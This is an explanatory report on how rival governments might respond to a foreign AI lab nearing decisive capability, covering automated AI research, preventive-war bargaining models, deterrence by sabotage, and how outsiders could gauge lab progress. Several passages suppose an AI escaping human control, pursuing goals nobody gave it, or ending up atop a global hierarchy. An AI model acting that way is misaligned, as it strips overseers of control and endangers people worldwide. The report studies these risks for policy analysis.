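# What rival states could do about a foreign private AI company nearing decisive capability

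## What would it mean for a foreign company to near decisive AI capability?

A few private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and several of them openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. If one of them came close, foreign governments might see this as a threat. They could accept the company's work, bargain over it, try to get the technology for themselves, or try to stop the company.

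Such companies are *frontier labs*, firms that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A lab's *host state* is the country whose law and protection it is under, which for OpenAI is the United States. A *rival state* is any other government that fears the lab's success would harm it. China is the clearest example, but a worried ally also counts, such as a French government that expected American AI to leave France at the mercy of the United States.

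A trained AI model is easy to copy because it consists of *model weights*, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run it. The Chinese lab Moonshot put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro online in November 2026 for anyone to download. Anthropic, an American lab, keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells only access to the models. A lab produces weights through a *training run*, which takes weeks or months. During the run, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly pass data through the model and adjust the weights a little each time. A lab that starts a run in March might have a finished model in June, but if something stops the chips in April, the model will be only partly trained.

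*Automated AI research* means AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. Today an engineer may have a model write the code for an experiment, but people still set much of the direction. Under full automation the AI would pick the experiment, run it, read the results and decide what to try next.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A state would have one if it could destroy every rival's nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation, and then stop anyone from rebuilding. The United States did not have one in 1945, although it was the only nuclear power, because it could not dictate to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years later.

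### Two fears

A rival state has reason to worry both if the lab succeeds and if it fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins its argument here. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The first fear is that the project works, and the company or its host state uses the AI to dominate everyone else. Because a company has no army, most versions of this fear involve the host state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the US government could buy the capability from a lab that stayed independent. The government has already shown interest. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest call the extreme outcome "trampling", which means using a decisive advantage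 to undermine another country's survival.

The second fear is that the company loses control of its AI, which then pursues goals nobody gave it. This could happen by accident, if automated research ran ahead of the lab's safeguards, or because one person deliberately released a dangerous system. The harm would spread beyond the host state. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if anyone starts fully automated research at full speed. They argue that safeguards on current models work only some of the time, and that no one can rehearse the later stages without running the risk that the rehearsal is meant to reduce. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive lead could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that an AI outside human control may end up at the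 top of it.

The two fears call for different reassurances. A credible American promise never to dominate other states would ease a rival's fear of domination, but not its doubts about the company's engineering. Even an ally that completely trusts Washington's intentions may have those doubts.

The people of a rival state would also bear the risk of an AI disaster without having any say in how much risk is acceptable. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of disaster if the alternative were falling behind.

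### From automated research to dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a lab could gain a decisive lead by automating its own AI research. In their example, a lab builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Software is easy to copy, so the lab runs 10,000 of them, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers working day and night. Progress would not be a million times faster, because experiments still take chips and time, but a tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year.

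A small lead grows once the leading lab automates its research. For example, a rival might be three months behind when the leader automates and begins making ten years of progress a year, measured at the old, human pace. If the rival never automates, then a year later the leader has made ten years of progress and the rival one, so the gap has grown from three months to more than nine years. If the rival automates when it reaches the same point, and gets the same tenfold speed-up, the gap settles at two and a half years. In both cases the gap grows because the leader automated first, even if its researchers are no better than the rival's. Both cases assume that the speed-up lasts and that the rival can't take a short cut, such as stealing the leader's work.

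The last step is turning a lead in AI into power over other states. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of such power. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear weapons still deterred a nuclear attack. Their examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel the nuclear deterrent, and only this level amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. AI might find submarines by making the ocean effectively transparent, pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

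If the path is real, a lab nears decisive capability some time before anyone has built a weapon. A rival would be alarmed once the lab's AI can take over the research, because everything after that could happen faster than a foreign ministry can respond.

### Reasons to doubt the path

Many specialists think the gains would come too slowly, or spread too widely, to be decisive. The first difficulty is that an advantage is not decisive while the victim can still do unacceptable damage in return, and a single missile submarine that escapes detection can destroy several cities. The attacker would need to find the submarines and launchers, stop missiles fired from any it missed, and be sure all this would work without a full test. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, and the analyst whose definition they adopt concludes that it is unlikely.

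Even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, as sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out. An AI might design an excellent interceptor in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build thousands of them, and satellites would photograph the factories. Rivals would use that time to respond, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that they could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think that spies would make any lead short-lived.

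These objections are strong against a sudden, total monopoly but weaker against a lesser outcome, in which one state gains a few years' lead in cyberweapons, drones and economic output and uses it aggressively. The objection about factories also doesn't apply to loss of control, which does not depend on anyone's procurement system. A rival government would have to judge all this from outside, in advance. Patell and Guest worry most that a threat that may be technically impossible could still look real enough to provoke an attack.

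### Where things stand in December 2026

Three American companies make the leading publicly available AI models. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), ranked such models on November 18 by a composite of tests in coding, science, knowledge and office work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, and Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for that model. On this evidence, no lab is far ahead, though the ranking excludes models the labs have not released.

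The best Chinese models with public weights are about three months behind the best proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3 the leading Chinese open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a September estimate of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

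Such numbers may understate how far the followers trail. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Under this version, the gap between the best closed and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or not. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than measured.

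The best outside evidence on the automation of research, the threshold that matters most, concerns one company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied it for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Readers also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at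 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

That study led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario of runaway AI progress "AI 2027", to bring its forecasts forward considerably. In the group's November 10 update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

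The forecast deserves attention and some caution. It relies most on the METR estimate, which is uncertain for the reasons just described, and the group's separate methods of extrapolation give dates from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. Other experts have been far more conservative. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey predates three years of fast progress, and many estimates have moved earlier since. The forecast is also for a superhuman AI researcher, which would put a lab only at the start of the claimed path to dominance and would not resolve the doubts about the later steps.

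### What a rival could do

A government that took the danger seriously would have several options, listed here roughly from quiet to violent:

- spy on the lab, and steal its model weights or copy the model's abilities through the service it sells;
- recruit, bribe or threaten the lab's staff;
- press the host government, through diplomacy, trade measures or the offer of a deal;
- disrupt training runs by cyberattack;
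- threaten to strike the data centres, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to deter bids for dominance by threats of sabotage;
- carry out the strike, with saboteurs, drones or missiles.

Few states could do all of these. China has capable hackers, nuclear weapons, trade leverage over Washington and labs of its own that could use a stolen model. Russia can match China in hacking and has more nuclear warheads, but it has no lab near the frontier and far fewer chips, so it would gain less from stealing a model. Iran has missiles and drones that can reach a data centre in the Gulf but not one in Texas, and it has little that Washington wants in trade. An uneasy ally is very unlikely to bomb a data centre, but it has access to the host government that the other three lack, and it sometimes controls something the labs need. The Dutch government,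 for example, decides where the company ASML may export the machines that make advanced chips.

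## When would a government act early and not wait?

The more forceful options are dangerous for the attacker too, since a strike on another country's data centres could start a war. A government would strike before the lab has harmed anyone only if it expected waiting to be worse. Such a strike is a *preventive attack*, meant to stop a threat that is still growing. Strictly speaking, a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, though writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both.

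### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree on who is stronger should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that they may still fail because of a commitment problem, which arises when one state is about to become much stronger. That state can promise to be moderate later, but nobody can hold it to the promise, and the other state knows this.

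Suppose a host state and a rival are dividing something worth 100. Today each would have an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 80). Both would prefer an even split, which gives each 50. But in two years the host's AI will give it a 90% chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 72 to the host (90% of 80), so the host will demand at least 72 and leave the rival no more than 28. Unless the rival gains a lot in the meantime, it does better by fighting now, which is worth 40.

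Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism is at work in several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts by a large amount, quickly, compared with what fighting would cost. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming rise in the other side's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the example Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and fighting pays. If war destroyed a third of the prize, the left side would be 0.27 against 0.33, and the rival would wait. If war destroyed half or more, no shift in power would be large enough. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than half, which is a strong reason for a nuclear-armed rival to hold back.

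According to Fearon, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, so it can have reason to act early even if it doesn't expect an invasion. China could be sure that no American president would attack it and still expect to lose every dispute over Taiwan and trade. A rival could have this fear even if it were certain of the host state's motives, because even a host with modest aims would be tempted to use its new bargaining power.

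One remedy is for the rising state to give away part of what makes it strong. Fearon's example is the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its neighbours make gains of their own. The equivalent in AI might be to give rivals a copy of the model, or the chips to train their own.

Preventive motives have contributed to wars. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing army. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, and thinks preventive motives usually combine with other causes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his theory to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state achieves it. The size of that risk depends mostly on how much superintelligence would shift the balance of power, which specialists dispute.

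### A rough calculation

A rival may fear an AI disaster as well as domination, and a simple calculation can cover both. Let q be the chance that the lab's project ends in domination or disaster, and L the loss to the rival if it does. Let s be the share of that risk that an attack would remove, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack pays when

s × q × L > C.

Suppose L = 100, s = 0.5 and C = 20. If the government thinks q is 0.3, an attack saves it an expected loss of 15, which is less than the cost. If it thinks q is 0.5, the attack saves 25 and is worth making. The break-even point is 0.4. The two cases differ only in what the government believes about the project. Expert forecasts of AI are so far apart that two agencies reading the same reports could easily arrive at 30% and 50%. This is also why Patell and Guest think signals of restraint from Washington could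 help even if they didn't fully convince anyone. The signals would only have to reduce a rival's fear to below the point at which it would attack.

The other numbers can rule out an attack however frightened the government is. Three American companies have models of similar ability, so wrecking one company's data centres would leave the other two running. If the attack removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be no better than waiting, even if disaster were otherwise certain. C could also be much higher than 20. A 10% chance of a nuclear exchange that would do the attacker 500 in harm adds 50 to C, and then attacking is worse than waiting at any value of q.

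A very large L causes a different problem. If the possible loss is unlimited and the cost of attacking is not, even the faintest suspicion justifies an attack under the formula. Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He writes that if analysts may imagine any ability that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere at once. He concludes that analysts should start by asking what even a superintelligence could not do.

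The formula also compares attacking now with doing nothing, but a government can wait and learn more. Suppose q is 0.5, and in six months the government will know for certain whether the project is dangerous. Attacking now gains 25 − 20 = 5. If the government waits, half the time it will learn that the project is harmless and avoid a war. The other half, it will learn that the project is dangerous, attack, and gain 50 − 20 = 30. Waiting is therefore worth 15 on average, three times as much as attacking now. But suppose the lab spreads its work over more sites while the government waits, so that a later attack would remove only a quarter of the risk. Waiting is then worth just 2.5, and the government does better to attack now.

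A government is most tempted to act early when it is worried and expects to lose the chance to act. Fast progress in AI could create that situation. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage contrasts AI with the Cold War, when the superpowers had years to develop a theory of deterrence, open channels between their militaries and build some confidence. By contrast, AI could transform the balance within weeks or months, or leaders could believe that it had, and they might then strike on incomplete information.

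### Would a shared danger make everyone slow down?

A rival with its own labs could try to reach decisive capability first instead of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a model in which the danger of an AI disaster does not discourage the two sides from hurrying, even though the danger of nuclear war discourages a first strike. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, circulated the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

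In the model two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and is then worth V. The leader gets most of this and the follower gets a share S, which Tan takes to be about zero. With probability 1 − π the AI is unsafe, and both states suffer a loss D. The payoffs are:

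- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster would be. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys AI although it expects a net loss, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

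For example, suppose I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 200 and S = 0. A state prefers leading to following once V passes 20, but deployment is worthwhile only when V passes 220. At V = 100, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100, so each state tries to lead, even though both would get zero if nobody deployed. Doubling D to 400 raises the second threshold to 420 but leaves the first at 20. A bigger potential disaster therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds without making states less willing to race.

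The rush to deploy gets worse if each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than the other's. Suppose each believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.5 and the other's with probability 0.4. With D at 200, getting there first then seems to reduce the expected damage by 20, which is more than the cost of deploying. Each state would rush to deploy even an AI with no economic value, because it would think this was safer than letting the other deploy first.

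Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. If it strikes and fails to destroy the other side's weapons, it invites a disastrous retaliation that it could have avoided by waiting. This threat deters both sides from striking. Tan finds no equivalent in the AI race. A state that waits could still be harmed by an accident with the leader's AI, and if that AI works, the follower cannot retaliate.

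This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, above all that somebody will deploy. If a state's restraint meant that neither side deployed, the alternative to leading would be worth zero instead of −100, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, the two states first choose whether to race, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the benefit of being first. Using another set of RAND models, Root also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

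Timing also matters, because in Tan's model AI gets safer the longer a state spends on safety research. The disaster terms cancel because he compares leading and following at the same moment, with the same chance of an accident. Suppose that by holding back, a state lets its rival deploy a year later, with a 70% chance of safety instead of 50%. The follower then expects −60, the same as the leader. If D were larger than 200, waiting would be better, so a large enough disaster can deter a state from trying to lead.

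The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. If the loser receives 40% of the benefits (S = 0.4), the threshold for racing rises from 20 to 100, and with an equal split racing would never be worthwhile. A losing state that kept a working nuclear deterrent might retain a substantial share.

Finally, the states in Tan's model cannot attack each other. Suppose a rival could halve the risk from the leader's project by attacking it, at a loss of 20 to itself. In the example with D at 200, the rival would then expect −70 (half of −100, minus 20). That is better than following at −100 but slightly worse than leading at −60. A country like China, which has strong labs, might therefore prefer to race, while Russia, which cannot win the race, would have more reason to consider sabotage. The option to attack might also make the leader more cautious, which is the hope behind Mutual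 Assured AI Malfunction.

### Why leaders might do nothing

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. In the calculation above, such a government would set q close to zero. Even a government that believed in the danger might be unable to remove it, since cyberattacks might not be enough. The two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

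Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

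Governments' disbelief in the threat is weak protection for the company because it could vanish quickly. A lab might announce that its AI now does all its research, or a serious accident might frighten a government that had ignored the subject. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rests on the expectation that leaders will change their minds. It predicts that leaders who understood the threat would probably accept limited military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, once diplomacy had failed. This is compatible with the forecast of inaction, which concerns leaders who are not convinced.

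Fearon doubts that AI could cancel the nuclear deterrent, and that doubt would apply even to leaders who took AI very seriously. He writes in the Perry World House volume that if missile defences became excellent, a nuclear state could smuggle bombs into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States. AI that made America many times richer would not change this, so Fearon sees no case for attacking to stop such AI.

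If Fearon is right, the shift in power that causes the commitment problem is much smaller for China or Russia than it seems. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, though few of them could attack the United States anyway. It also has little bearing on the fear of losing control of an AI, because nuclear weapons cannot deter an AI that does not care about threats to cities. Fearon says he has no considered view on that fear.

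The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables it uses:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well an attack would work;
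- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The second and third correspond to s and C, and the others largely determine q and L. Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to come quickly and to last for whoever is first.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. Here, that suggests the host state is more likely to attack than the rival. One plausible reason is that a state with working AGI knows the technology is real and may have new weapons that make an attack easier. A rival that expected this would have one more reason to act before the lab succeeded. Their study rests on political reasoning about a technology nobody has yet used in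 war, so its "low" is a judgement, not a measured frequency.

### What happened with nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice when an adversary was about to get nuclear weapons. Striking those adversaries was easier than striking the United States would be, because none of them yet had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. President Kennedy was worried enough that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also looked at air strikes and covert raids. State Department planners argued that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, and that a strike might miss undiscovered facilities and would delay the programme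 by a few years at most. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers chose not to make an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb on October 16, although American intelligence had judged in August that a test that year was unlikely.

Despite the worst American fears, China did not use the bomb to dominate Asia, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. This one outcome shows that a government can badly overestimate q, though it does not prove that waiting was safe. An attack in 1964 would have looked necessary to those who ordered it, and nobody could later have proved them wrong.

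On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had built for Iraq. The timing is consistent with a government acting before it loses the opportunity. Once the reactor was fueled and running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material over the city, so Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before then. The raid achieved its immediate aim with little military loss, though the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

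The raid's longer-term effect is disputed. Its defenders say it kept Saddam Hussein from having the bomb at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq responded with a larger, secret uranium enrichment programme that foreign inspectors did not see. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the years of inspections that followed finally ended the programme.

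Iran's nuclear programme had already survived sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, when Israel attacked it on June 13, 2025. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed leading scientists and commanders. On June 22 the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days.

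The strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Before the attack Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards it suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for all of this material. The attackers had gained time, but they knew less about what was left of the programme. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again.

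## Could a rival tell how close the company is?

A rival has to judge from outside how close a lab is to decisive capability. It can estimate the lab's computing power fairly well, because the largest data centres are too big to hide. It is much harder to find out how good the lab's unreleased models are, what its researchers have discovered and how much of its research is already automated.

### Finding the data centres

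Anyone who buys commercial satellite images can find the main AI data centers, and the research group Epoch AI does so for the public. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. According to the news site TechSpot, Epoch estimates that one site in its database, Meta's Prometheus complex in New Albany, Ohio, draws roughly 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion to build. The evidence for such estimates includes permits for gas turbines and aerial images of cooling equipment. An intelligence agency with its own satellites can presumably do better.

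Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how detection gets worse as a data centre shrinks. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Power draw | H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Large cooling towers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
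| 1 MW | 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts are rough, and the first is probably too low because it misses some Chinese and company-owned sites. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

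Electricity use is a weak clue to whether a site is an AI facility. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, so a load of 10 MW doesn't identify an AI facility. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. A foreign government would also need the local utility's records, and a lab that generated its own power would not appear in them.

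Koopmanschap and Barten think a lab would find it difficult to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They note that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The leading American labs rely on sites far larger than those that might be hidden, and these sites are already on public maps, so for now a rival's main problem is finding out what the chips there are being used for.

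Labs can use the same site to run experiments, train models or serve customers, so an outsider might notice little when the work changes. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes one such change. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. An analyst watching the power lines would probably have seen nothing unusual.

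### Four problems for a government that watches

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on the United States and China being able to follow each other's progress, and that they can't do it reliably. He describes four problems, which also affect a rival that doesn't know about the proposal.

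Chips and buildings are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can do more with the same hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, and a count of DeepSeek's chips would not have predicted it. R1 roughly caught up with American models but did not overtake them, so the surprise did not give DeepSeek dominance.

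Arnold also worries that a lab might make a breakthrough, and use it or lose control of it, before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. The extra time helps only if the rival notices when full automation begins. Satellites would not detect this change, because the same chips would be running different software.

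The third difficulty is that AI development is spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. This seems the least serious of his four problems today, because the biggest training runs still need enormous data centres. It would become more serious if better algorithms let a lab do dangerous work in small data centres.

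Finally, spying on a lab can itself make a conflict worse. Hackers or informants who can see how far a lab has got can often take its secrets too. The host state can't be sure which they came for, so it will probably respond with more secrecy. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker than it was.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt a policy of deterrence. Even without such a policy, they argue, spies would watch foreign labs and military hackers would prepare attacks on them. They think deterrence would help, because it would give states a reason to accept inspections and checks on where chips are.

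The reply is right about where the danger comes from, because no deterrence agreement exists in December 2026 and a rival still can't see into an American lab. But Arnold's worry remains, since a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel bound to act on weak evidence. The inspections would also need the host state's consent, and Arnold points out that some of the proposed tools, such as AI-assisted verification, don't exist yet.

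### What the company gives away

A foreign analyst can also learn a lot from what labs publish. Product releases are the most reliable source because anyone can test a released model, but labs keep newer models to themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady pace with one jump in ability, at Mythos, but that progress is clearly speeding up when the unreleased models are included. A rival that tested only public models could miss this acceleration.

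*Securities filings* are useful because a listed company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. They show revenue, spending and large contracts. A lab that commits to buying far more computing power expects to need it, but the filing may not show whether the chips are for research or for customers. Filings also appear weeks after the period they describe, which is a long delay if research is moving quickly.

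*Safety reports* address the question most directly, but the company chooses what to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluator METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

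A rival that stole the private documents might still not have known how close Anthropic was. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

*Staff statements* can show what insiders are worried about. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A foreign analyst could take this as a sincere warning from someone who has seen the unreleased models, or might suspect that OpenAI wanted its competitors to slow down or wanted to impress investors.

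Even honest insiders can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 trial described in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), software developers felt that AI was making them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

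### OpenAI's figures on automated research

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without any help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

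An analyst might try to extend the trend. If the rate for the shorter tasks doubled again in seven months, it would reach 92% in May 2027. If it rose in a straight line, it would reach 92% in December 2027. Two data points are too few to tell which is more likely, and the seven-month difference could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to wait.

The tasks also changed between March and October, which makes the trend uncertain. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a tenth of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 26%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and assign them more of those tasks, raising the easy share to 45%, the rate becomes 47%, although the agents are no better. OpenAI's agents probably did improve, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

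The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Such weak spots can slow the whole process. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher's output can at most double until the other half speeds up too. For similar reasons, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that a huge increase in the code a lab produces need not mean an equal increase in research.

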